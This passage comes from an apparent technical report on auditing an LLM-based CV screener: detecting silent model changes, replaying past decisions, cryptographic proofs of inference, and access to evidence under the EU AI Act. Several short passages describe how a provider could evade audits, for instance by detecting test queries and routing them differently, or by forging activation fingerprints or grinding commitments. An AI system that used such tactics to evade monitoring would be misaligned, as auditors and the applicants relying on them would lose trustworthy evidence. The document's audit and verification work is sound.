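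Their alarm rule was strict. They compared each 24 hours of responses with the previous 24 hours, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The rise from 0.55 to 0.60 in the earlier example gives an S of 0.10 and would not have counted. The method can often detect a single training step in the laboratory, but the field count includes only large, sudden changes, so it probably misses many small ones and any drift spread over several days.

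The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's endpoints, which they observed for a combined 6.9 years. If changes occur independently at a steady rate, the true rate could still be as high as 0.43 large changes per endpoint per year, at one-sided 95% confidence.

In early 2026, Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. One was Together AI's switch to a different Mistral model, the only change a public changelog directly confirmed. Two others affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected requests for that model to a newer version on 23 January, and the researchers suggest the other two companies may have made a similar switch. Hourly monitoring would have cost an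 average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

Eight changes in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability data. The two projects covered different services at different times with different alarm rules, so the gap doesn't show that providers now make more changes. Nearly all the alarms in both projects lack outside confirmation.

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a third monitoring project, Stability Monitor, which several of them built at Project VAIL. In December 2025 it reported a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. A month earlier, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at DeepInfra had triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot,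 triggered none. DeepInfra may have been changing its system constantly or spreading requests over machines that gave different answers. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such variation makes it harder to tell a change from a service that is always somewhat unstable.

### Testing every day

An auditor who tests an unchanged system every day for 30 days, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰) if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.17% for each daily test. With a baseline of 1,000 runs, detecting a rise from 0.55 to 0.75 then takes about 103 runs a day instead of 47.

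That remedy requires the auditor to decide in advance how many tests to run. Stability Monitor uses e-values, which let the auditor keep adding evidence for as long as the monitoring lasts. An e-value is a score for the evidence in one test, built so that its average is at most 1 if the system hasn't changed. If the auditor multiplies the scores of successive independent tests, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 while the system stays the same. Tests that share a baseline aren't fully independent, which is another reason to make the baseline large.

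Accumulated evidence can reveal a change too small for any single test to detect. Leshin and colleagues made five kinds of change to models on their own server and checked them hourly, with 800 short requests per check. The first check after the change detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and a compressed copy. A reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

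The time of each test matters too, because server load varies with the hour. Tschisgale and Wulff found weak evidence of a daily and weekly rhythm in GPT-4o. An auditor who compares a Monday morning with a Saturday night could mistake such a rhythm for a lasting change. Comparing one full day with the next controls for the hour but not for the day of the week.

### From an alarm to a cause

None of these tests identifies what changed. New weights, a different GPU and an extra line in the system prompt can all shift the same numbers. Miao and colleagues kept each model the same and changed only its settings or instructions. When they added a persona or told GPT-6 Sol to prefer a certain option, every audit raised an alarm. For DeepSeek Flash, an instruction to answer directly or in lower case triggered an alarm in at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive to minor changes,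 passing at least 69% of audits under each one. A company that received such an alarm might wrongly accuse its supplier of swapping the model.

A detected change may also have no effect on the decisions under audit. In one of the 37 cases, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts tokens to text. When Gao and colleagues compared services on programming problems, the statistical distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. A model's response to "x" could change greatly while the applicant's chance of FIT stays at 0.55.

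The applicant's chances may also fall because the employer adds a requirement for continuous employment to the job description. A test that sends "x" straight to the provider will not detect this, because the provider's system has not changed.

An auditor's access limits the choice of test. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also make tests more expensive, as OpenAI did on 24 September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. B3IT needs the first token that the model writes, so the researchers couldn't use it on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that left the reasoning text out of their responses. A test of the first token can also miss changes that affect only later text,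 such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

Finally, the provider may treat the auditor's requests differently from everyone else's. A company that recognised the letter "x" as a test could store the old response and keep returning it. Miao and colleagues point out that a relay could send suspected audit questions to the advertised model and ordinary requests to a cheaper one. Differences can also arise without any intent to deceive, for example if the auditor's account uses different servers from the employer's. Passing the test therefore shows only that the system was stable for the auditor's requests, and other evidence is needed to prove which model handled a particular applicant's CV.

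### A procedure for the CV screener

An auditor who expects to monitor the screener for several months could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of reference cases and store their exact text. The set should include clear passes, clear failures and borderline CVs, along with a few near-tied prompts if the screener runs at temperature 0. Send each case both directly to the model with the stored instructions and through the employer's complete system. If only the results from the complete system change, the cause is probably on the employer's side.
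2. Spread the runs over all hours and days of the week. Use the employer's normal account and mix the reference cases with real applications.
3. Collect a baseline for at least two weeks before looking for changes. Three runs an hour give about 1,000 runs of each borderline CV in that time. During the same period, run a sample of real past applications, say 300 CVs five times each, and keep the labels. The auditor can't collect these labels after a change unless the provider still offers the old version.
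4. Write down the alarm rule before monitoring starts, including the statistic, the threshold, and an allowance for repeated tests. After an alarm, repeat the test on fresh runs before reporting a change.
5. If the second test confirms the change, run the 300 real CVs again, five times each, and compare the new labels with the stored ones.

The last comparison should measure how often two labels for the same CV disagree. The overall pass rate is a worse measure because it can stay the same when some applicants' chances rise and others' fall. Suppose two baseline runs disagree 7% of the time, two new runs also disagree 7% of the time, and a baseline run and a new run disagree 10% of the time. Only the extra 3 percentage points are evidence of a change.

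The same figures give the size of the change. If p is a CV's old chance of FIT and q its new one, twice the disagreement between the periods, minus the disagreement within the old period and within the new one, equals 2(p − q)². Here the result is 0.20 − 0.07 − 0.07 = 0.06, so the average squared change is 0.03, as if every CV's chance of FIT had moved by about 17 percentage points. The change may be concentrated in a few CVs, which the auditor can find by comparing each CV's labels across the two periods and rerunning the CVs that seem to have changed most. To check whether 0.06 could be noise, the auditor can shuffle each CV's ten labels between the two periods many times and count how often the result is at least 0.06.

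## Can a past decision be reproduced or verified?

Statistical tests can show that the screener changed between March and April, but they can't confirm that it returned NOT FIT for the applicant in March. An auditor can try to check that with a replay, which reruns the decision from its stored inputs and configuration. If a replay is impossible, the auditor may still be able to verify the stored output another way.

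People who ask for a "reproducible" decision may want any of four things:

- The same bytes: the screener returns exactly the text it returned in March, including any reasoning and quotations.
- The same decision: the screener returns NOT FIT again, perhaps in different words.
- The same use of a rule: the auditor takes the stored model output as given and checks what the employer's software did with it, such as rejecting an applicant who scored 48 against a cut-off of 50.
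- Proof of origin: the auditor confirms that a stated model produced the stored output from the stored input, without necessarily generating the output again.

Identical bytes guarantee an identical decision, but a matching label may be luck if the employer didn't keep the seed.

### What a replay needs

The label depends on everything that affects the model's scores and everything that turns those scores into a choice. A record that supports a replay therefore needs:

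- the exact text of the CV and the instructions, including the system prompt;
- any documents the software retrieved, and the results of any tools it called;
- the model snapshot;
- the temperature, the other sampling settings and the seed;
- the version and settings of the software that runs the model;
- the GPU model and its driver.

Employers can easily lose tool results, because a web search repeated a month later may return something else. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents develop trading strategies. For each run, the system stores the instructions given to each stage, the result of every tool call and the output of every stage, including outputs that later failed a check. With a record like this, an auditor can feed the stored search result back to the model instead of searching again.

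One missing item can make a replay return a different decision. Suppose the seed makes the software draw the number 0.57, and the software returns FIT if the draw is below the model's probability of FIT. If that probability is 0.55, every replay returns NOT FIT. But suppose the employer didn't keep the job description that the software retrieved in March, and the current version raises the applicant's probability to 0.60. A replay with the same seed now returns FIT, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the employer falsified the record.

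An auditor needs the software version as well as the seed to reproduce a decision. According to *DiFR*, most modern programs for running language models choose each token by adding random numbers to the tokens' scores, rather than by comparing a single random number with the probabilities. Programs that use different methods could therefore give different labels from the same seed and the same probabilities.

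It also matters who chooses the seed. An employer who could pick a seed after seeing its result would need about two tries on average to get whichever label it wanted for this CV, and the replay would still match. A seed that depends on a number supplied by the applicant or an auditor would prevent this, provided that the employer can't restart the process with a new number.

### Batch-invariant serving

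Even a complete record of a request isn't enough to reproduce a decision if the server's rounding depends on other people's requests. Batch-invariant serving solves this by performing each sum in the same order, however many requests the server is processing. To do this, Thinking Machines had to adapt normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which all involve long sums.

For matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to use the same GPU routine for every batch size instead of the fastest one for each. This ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Attention is harder. The standard software might split a sum over 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250 on one run and a different number of parts on another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

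In Thinking Machines' speed test, one GPU running Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with the standard software. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with better attention code took 42, which is 62% longer than the standard software. In Suzuki's test with eight senders at once, batch invariance added 18% to the running time. The two tests used different models, hardware and workloads, so the difference between 62% and 18% isn't a measure of how much the technique has improved. vLLM, the open-source program Suzuki used, still labels batch invariance as beta, and one of the three models in Suzuki's test, Qwen3.8-27B, could not run with it.

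### Reproducing a whole pipeline

The model is often only one stage of a system that also reads scanned pages and searches for relevant passages, and any stage can vary. Suzuki's second experiment tested a complete system on 337 public FDA documents (3,150 pages) about blood glucose meters. The system extracted the text, split it into chunks and converted each chunk into a list of numbers for searching. For each of 776 device-requirement pairs, it retrieved the six most relevant chunks, and Gemma 4 31B wrote an assessment with a label, a reason and quotations. At every stage, the software stored a hash of the data, a short code that in practice changes if even one byte changes.

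Suzuki then repeated the process under conditions that should not change the results. Some reruns started from an empty database, processed the documents in reverse order, ran up to 16 assessments at once, or stopped halfway and resumed. Others ran on a later day or on a different machine with the same GPU model. The hashes matched for all 337 documents and all 776 assessments. Four runs on a second set of documents, about infusion pumps, also matched one another.

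The results changed when Suzuki replaced an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU with an H100 and kept the software and settings the same. The extracted text differed for 10 of the 43 documents with scanned pages, and the numbers used to search the documents differed for every document. As a result, the system retrieved different passages for 126 of the 776 assessments. The label changed on 34 assessments (4.4%), including 30 of the 650 where the model received exactly the same prompt on both GPUs. Eleven days later, a second H100 machine reproduced the first one's results exactly, so the GPU model caused the changes, not random variation.

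Changing one software setting had a similar effect. Suzuki lowered the maximum number of input tokens the server processes in a single step from 16,600 to 4,096. When the server handled one assessment at a time, all the outputs stayed the same. With eight at once, one run differed from the original on 122 outputs and another on 114, and the two runs differed from each other on 143. At most 8 labels changed in either run, however. Batch invariance failed because the software had to split long prompts across steps, and how it split them depended on which other prompts were waiting.

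Other stages need the same care as the model. When the software that reads scanned pages lacked batch invariance, the text it extracted changed for 13 of 42 documents. Elasticsearch, a widely used search program, returned different results for 3 of 33 queries after Suzuki rebuilt its default vector index from identical data. In the CV case, either fault could change the model's input.

The stored hashes let an auditor find the first stage that differs, which isn't possible by comparing labels alone. But nobody outside Suzuki's company has repeated the experiment, and it used only one model to write the assessments. Hardware is also a problem for old decisions, because organisations may have to keep records longer than a particular GPU remains available. Suzuki recommends archiving the weights, drivers and software, then rerunning the assessments on any new hardware and listing those that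 change.

### Models behind a commercial service

Suzuki could control all this by running a downloadable model on a private server. Customers of a closed service control much less. Of the 14 commercial deployments in Suzuki's first experiment, the eight running GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a temperature of 0 and ran at their default settings. The four Gemini deployments accepted the setting, but Google's documentation says the models ignore it. Only the two Claude Haiku 4.5 deployments, each on a different service, ran at temperature 0. Suzuki adds that providers call their seeds "best effort" and say temperature 0 is not "fully deterministic".

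A version identifier doesn't fill the gap, because it supplies only one of the items a replay needs, the snapshot.

Suzuki cites notices from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that providers also retire hosted models on months' notice. Once a model is retired, an auditor can replay a decision only if the provider has kept the weights and agrees to run them with the March software on the March type of hardware. An employer that wants to replay decisions for years should therefore choose a model whose weights it can store and run itself, because otherwise it will eventually have only its stored outputs.

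### Checking a stored answer by recomputation

An auditor who can't reproduce the exact bytes can test whether the stored answer is close enough to what the stated model would have produced. *DiFR* proposes a method called Token-DiFR, which requires the model's weights, the input and the seed. The auditor puts the prompt and the complete stored answer through the model together, which often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as writing the answer one token at a time. For each position in the answer, the auditor works out which token the seed should have selected and how far the stored token falls short of it:

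shortfall = (s_v + T × g_v) − (s_c + T × g_c)

Here v is the token the auditor's copy selects, c is the token in the stored answer, s is a token's score, T is the temperature, and g is the random number generated from the seed for each token.

Suppose the CV screener runs at temperature 1, and the seed produces random numbers of 0.30 for FIT and 0.65 for NOT FIT. Adding these to the model's scores of 2.20 and 2.00 gives totals of 2.50 and 2.65, so the software should choose NOT FIT. The shortfall is zero if the stored label is NOT FIT and 0.15 if it is FIT. Rounding that changes the gap between the scores by at most 0.01 cannot explain a shortfall of 0.15. For this CV, such rounding could change the label in only about 1 in 200 runs (2 × 0.01 × 0.55 × 0.45).

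However, an auditor can't tell from a single label which model produced it. If a compressed copy of the screener gave this CV a 0.60 chance of FIT, the same seed would give a different label on only 5% of runs. *DiFR* therefore averages the shortfall over many tokens. When an honest provider used the stated model, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could identify a copy compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but it needed between 1,000 and 5,000 to detect a subtler form of compression. If a screener returns only a label, the auditor would have to pool the results of many applicants.

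On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model tested at 30 billion parameters, harmless differences between two types of GPU made it hard to detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The method adds no overhead for the provider, but the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model and the service must disclose its seed, which rules out most closed services.

A variant called Activation-DiFR needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. The provider stores a short numerical fingerprint of the model's activations with the answer, and the auditor recomputes the fingerprint and compares the two. But a dishonest provider could write its own answer, run the real model on that text and store a valid fingerprint. A match would therefore show that the provider ran the stated model on the text, but not that the model generated it.

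### Commitments and sampled proofs

All these checks assume that the record is genuine. An employer could invent a complete record in April, and it would replay perfectly if the employer had used the real model to create it. A cryptographic commitment can prevent this by committing the employer to a file's exact contents through a short code, such as a hash, that doesn't reveal them. If the employer had included a commitment to the full record in its March rejection letter, it could not replace the record later without the auditor noticing.

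A commitment doesn't show that the record was true. As *TensorCommitments* (2026) points out, a provider can commit to a transcript from a different model, so the auditor also has to check some of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all of a run's intermediate values, then reveals those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12. zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the entire computation, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B. The lightweight proof is larger, at 3.4 MB against zkLLM's 183 kB, and it leaves everything off the path unchecked.

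In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) applied a similar idea to Llama-2-70B. They divided the computation into 163 chunks and committed to the values at every boundary between chunks. They then proved the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer, and three others chosen at random. Producing the proof took 1,259 seconds, and the verifier could check it in 46 seconds without the weights. The model's own computation took 97.4% of the total time, which implies that the whole process took well over ten hours for an input and answer of at most eight tokens.

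If exactly one of the other 161 chunks is false, this check has a 3 in 161 (1.9%) chance of selecting it. An auditor would need 37 independent audits of the same fault to have an even chance of catching it. Sampling can therefore deter a provider that cheats regularly, but it offers little assurance about one applicant's rejection.

The random number must also come from someone other than the provider, and only after the provider has committed. If the random choice depends only on the provider's own commitment, the provider can falsify a value, see which chunks the auditor would check, and try again until the check misses the false value. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. Lim and Yong didn't use an outside random number in their performance tests, and their test parameters might allow whoever generated them to forge proofs.

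### Proving the whole computation

The strongest evidence is a proof that covers every step. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a way to prove that a stated model produced an entire answer from a stated prompt. The proof also covers the random choice of each token, which uses a seed that depends on a number from the client. For 4,096 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B, one GPU produced the proof in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. At that price, an employer could prove 1,000 decisions of that length for about $64. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Each proof is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to verify.

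Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, which means they reveal some information beyond the fact being proved. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg compares with Sable, keeps the weights secret. It has proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. On one H100, FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second, so a 1,024-token input takes roughly nine seconds.

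By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the first token after the input, and it doesn't cover random sampling. That would be enough for a screener that returns its label immediately at temperature 0, but not for the constructed screener, which draws its label at temperature 1. Some other systems have not yet produced a proof for a full model of useful size. For example, *NanoZK* (2026) measured complete transformer blocks only at small widths and projected the proving time for GPT-2.

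These proof systems work on whole numbers, so they prove runs of an integer version of the model, not the usual floating-point one. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the standard version at 86.3% of positions in a test text. An applicant whose labels are nearly tied could easily get different results from the two versions. The employer would have to make its decisions with the integer version from the start because proving a later run of that version is not evidence that an earlier floating-point run took place, as Lim and Yong note.

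*IMMACULATE* (2026) does not require an exact match. The provider commits to the scores behind each choice of token, so an auditor can reproduce the choices. The provider then proves how far those scores are from the ones the advertised full-precision model would have given. The auditor must still decide how large a difference to accept, and even a tiny difference could have changed the label in a near tie.

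An auditor can replace the mathematical proof with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which code it ran. Solberg acknowledges that alternatives like this one need much less computation than Sable's proofs, but the auditor must trust the hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses such an environment to recompute parts of a recorded run. Matching hashes confirm that nobody altered the stored data, and a comparison that tolerates small rounding differences confirms the calculation.

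| Method | What a successful check shows | Reported cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with batch invariance | The recorded set-up still gives the same bytes | 18% (Suzuki) to 62% (Thinking Machines) longer running time | Qwen3-235B |
| Token-DiFR | The stored tokens fit the stated model and seed, within rounding | None for the provider; one pass through the model for the auditor | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
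| Sampled proof (Lim and Yong) | The prompt and answer match the committed values, and the sampled chunks are correct | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 chunks, plus the model's own computation | Llama-2-70B |
| Full proof (Solberg) | The stated integer model produced the whole answer | 41 to 50 times the running time of the model | Qwen2.5-32B |
| FlashProve, default setting | The stated integer model would choose this next token | About nine seconds per 1,024-token input | Llama 4 Maverick |

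### Replaying the rule without the model

An employer that can't reproduce a model's answers can still use them in a reproducible way. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes a procedure that queries a model at temperature 0, then queries the same model with a different prompt and a model from another family with the original prompt. A fixed rule compares the three answers and returns one of five outcomes. The system acts automatically only if all three agree, and sends every other case to a person.

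The rule contains no randomness and calls no model, so applying it to the stored answers always gives the same outcome. Suppose the screener labels the applicant NOT FIT with both prompts, but the other model labels her FIT. The outcome is "disagree", so a recruiter has to decide. If the employer rejected her automatically, anyone with the record could show that it broke its own rule. The record must include the rule's version, because a later version might treat the same answers differently.

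The stored record replays exactly, but a new request might route the applicant's case differently. Chejarla repeated the calls for 9,600 combinations of a model and a question, on a hosted service that offered no seed. The first model's answer changed in 7.7% of them, and the decision whether to act automatically changed in 5.2%.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) makes a more general case for this approach. The authors would let the model's work vary but fix in advance the conditions a result must meet before it takes effect. They would also record the starting point, the steps taken and the outcome of the check. They illustrate the idea with software development but don't test it experimentally. In hiring, an employer could require that every rejection cite a missing qualification and that software confirm the CV doesn't list it. Two runs might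 still label the same applicant differently, but neither could reject her for lacking a licence that appears on her CV.

### Reproducing a mistake

Suppose the auditor has the complete March record, a commitment made at the time, and a replay that reproduces the NOT FIT output byte for byte. Together these are strong evidence of what happened. They also show that the draw of 0.57 was above 0.55, the probability the model gave to FIT, but they don't explain why that probability was 0.55 and not 0.80. To find out, the auditor would have to change the CV and rerun the model, or examine the model's internals. Such experiments are easier to interpret when the system replays exactly.

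A replay also does not show that the applicant was unsuitable. Suzuki did not measure how often the 776 assessments were correct. Chejarla checked answers to exam, maths and trivia questions, and found that 5.4% of the answers the three-answer rule accepted automatically were wrong. The rule accepts those wrong answers again on every replay.

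## What evidence can an auditor obtain?

Replaying the applicant's March rejection would require a complete record, which probably no single organisation holds. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that each participant in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only the components it manages. In the CV case, a recruitment-software company between the employer and the model's provider may add instructions that neither has read. Even if the auditor can download the model's weights, the prompts, filters and retrieval software around the model can remain hidden. The auditor therefore has to collect evidence from several parties, each of which may have a reason to refuse.

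### Eight kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it shows | What it cannot show | Who usually holds it | Usual ground for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision logs | Which text went in and which label came out | Why the model gave that label, or whether another run would give it | Employer or software vendor | Other applicants' privacy, or nobody recorded them |
| Change records | When a prompt, model, setting or server program changed, and who approved it | Whether the change affected any decision | Employer for prompts, provider for servers | Trade secrets, or nobody recorded them |
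| Validation reports | How the system did on test cases before release | How it treated this applicant, or how it performs now | Provider or vendor | Trade secrets |
| Repeated-run results | How often the label changed on identical inputs during the test | Which label the applicant received, or how the system behaved at other times | Whoever ran the test | Cost, or nobody ran the test |
| Test environment | How the system responds to altered CVs | Whether the live system has the same set-up | Employer or vendor | Cost and security |
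| Log probabilities | How close the two labels were | Why they were close | Provider, if the service returns them | Trade secrets, or nobody recorded them |
| Weights | How the model computes its scores | Past runs, prompts and server conditions | Provider | Trade secrets and security |
| Staff interviews | Why people chose a prompt or cut-off, and how they use the labels | What the system did on a particular run | Employer and provider | Cost and staff privacy |

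When secrecy or privacy is a concern, a company can often still give the auditor limited access, for instance by letting the auditor read the logs on its premises. But it can't provide logs it never kept. Cost is a weak excuse for not keeping decision logs in a system like this one. If the text sent to the model takes up 20 kilobytes per applicant, 10,000 applications take up 200 megabytes, which fits easily on a laptop.

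Some evidence is less relevant than it looks. The accuracy figure in a validation report may come from a single run over the test CVs, which can't measure consistency. The auditor should ask how many times the developer ran each case and whether the individual labels still exist. A test environment may lack the live system's connection to the job-description database, in which case the auditor would be measuring the pass rate for a different input.

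Interviews can uncover things that the software doesn't store. Suppose a recruiter mentions that she reruns a CV whenever the label surprises her. For an applicant with a 0.55 chance of FIT, rerunning the CV once after any NOT FIT would raise the chance of passing to about 0.80 (1 − 0.45²). If the software keeps only the last label, the log would show one decision per applicant, and the auditor couldn't tell from it that some applicants had a second chance.

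### Who is asking

How much evidence an auditor can obtain depends on the auditor's relationship to the company. Cen and Alur distinguish between internal auditors, who belong to the company; external auditors, whom the company hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire.

An internal auditor at the employer may be able to read the logs and question the recruiters within a day. But the auditor has no right to the provider's records beyond what the employer's contract with the provider grants, and reports to people with a stake in the findings. A hired outside auditor is more independent, but has to negotiate access with the company paying for the audit. That company can define the assignment so narrowly that an auditor can complete it honestly without running the same CV twice.

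Regulators can demand documents that a company would rather withhold, but they depend on what the law required the company to record, and many have few staff who could interpret a model's activations. Courts can order a party to produce evidence and can hear witnesses under oath, but they deal with one dispute at a time, often long after the decision, when the provider may have withdrawn the model.

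Missing records can help the party that failed to keep them. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test with a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If a court presumes that an employer acted properly, a job applicant without logs can't prove otherwise. If the employer must justify its decision once the applicant has raised a reasonable doubt, missing records weaken the employer's case instead. Lawmakers choose between these rules, and their choice probably affects what companies store more than any technical standard does.

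The applicant has the least access, and usually can't send the screener anything except another application. Researchers sometimes get round this with "sock puppets", programs that impersonate ordinary users of a service. A sock puppet could submit invented CVs through the employer's website, but a hundred copies of one CV would soon attract attention. The replies would also reflect both the screener's labels and whatever the recruiters did afterwards.

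### How much access is enough?

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. One reason is that it lets the auditor test the actual system. The same training data or code can produce many different models, so an auditor who has studied only the data or code can't say how the finished screener treats a CV. The same test also works after the developer replaces the model, which is useful for a system that keeps changing, and the company need not disclose its code or data. Testing people this way would be much harder, because an auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring and have them assess a set of applications, and those people could hide their real preferences.

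Cen and Alur acknowledge that the minimum isn't always sufficient. Queries can't establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and intent matters in much of US law. One of their examples suggests that access to the training objective might also help. Around 2017, an objective behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. The problem went undetected until 2019. An auditor who had read the objective earlier might have asked the company to justify it.

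Casper and colleagues argue that an audit limited to queries is not rigorous. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. Queries also don't show which part of the system produced a decision. If a filter rejects CVs with missing dates before the model reads them, the auditor sees only the rejection and may blame the model. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

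Casper and colleagues illustrate what white-box access could add with the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. Sample conversations might not reveal pandering, but if no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander to those views. The same test would seldom settle whether the CV screener penalises employment gaps, because a model that processes CVs competently will probably represent a gap whether or not it penalises it.

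Cen and Alur set out the minimum an auditor needs, while Casper and colleagues describe what a demanding audit needs, so their positions are closer than they seem. They still differ over how readily an auditor should ask for more than the minimum. Cen and Alur consider evidence from outside the trained model less conclusive and think full access to the development process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues want both the model's internals and the surrounding documents whenever an audit has to be thorough.

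The most important evidence for the applicant's complaint is the decision logs and change records, which the dispute leaves out. Neither queries nor the weights would establish which label she received in March or what the job description said at the time. An auditor who can get only one concession beyond black-box access should therefore ask for the logs and change records before the weights.

"Black-box access" can also be very limited. An auditor with a limit of 20 queries could run the applicant's CV 20 times, and the resulting pass rate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The agreement should specify the number of runs, whether the auditor can repeat identical inputs, and whether the queries go to the employer's complete system or only to the model.

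Security is a better reason for controlling access than for refusing it. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors more without letting the weights leave the developer's computers:

- The auditor sends analysis programs through an API, and the developer's servers run them on the model. This requires careful design, because some outputs, such as weights multiplied by activations, could let someone reconstruct the weights.
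- The auditor develops tests on a mock model with mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones.
- The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, inspects nuclear sites in person.
- Contracts and professional rules penalise leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

Casper and colleagues want the audit report to disclose what access the auditor had, whichever arrangement the parties choose. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the system passed a thorough test or only answered a few questions.

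### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lists software that filters job applications as a high-risk use in Annex III. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. According to Springlex's copy of the official text, *Article 12 Record-keeping*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

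Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so it does not list what each entry in a CV screener's log must contain. The biometric requirements, reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Those records would not be enough to replay a decision, because the requirements don't mention the model version, the settings or the seed. An auditor could still argue that a screener's log without a model version fails its purpose, since nobody could use it to identify a substantial modification.

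Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* states that providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance notes, gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. If an applicant complains in the seventh month, the provider and deployer may therefore both have lawfully deleted the logs.

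Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule about repeated runs, but it does not expressly require anyone to run identical inputs more than once. A system whose individual labels keep changing might still satisfy the wording if its overall accuracy stays steady.

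None of these duties applies to the employer yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Further copies of the same type and model share this exemption, so an employer could buy an old screener in 2028 and owe no logs under the Act. An auditor who thinks a new model or prompt has ended the exemption would need the change records to prove it.

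The Act also gives people a right to an explanation. According to Prighter's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on an Annex III system if it affects them significantly and, in their view, adversely. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The employer could truthfully reply that the screener makes a recommendation, a recruiter decides, and experience and skills matter most, without telling the applicant that the recommendation was almost as likely to have gone the other way.

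It's uncertain whether she can use this right before December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, and the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 is unchanged, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter.

### What authorities can see

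Under Article 74 of the Act, national market surveillance authorities can obtain a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can also demand source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. This resembles a compromise between the positions of Cen and Alur and of Casper and colleagues, because an authority starts with less intrusive evidence and asks for more if that isn't enough.

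Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, have a separate route under the Omnibus. They must send requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary. The route covers only information that somebody created or maintained under the Act, so a company that had no duty to log has nothing to hand over. These bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question a company directly.

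The European Commission's AI Office instead supervises some systems, including those built into very large online platforms. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that withholds information. It has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. If a company broke the rules on 1 March 2028, the AI Office could fine it until March 2033, but the company would have to keep that day's logs only until September 2028.

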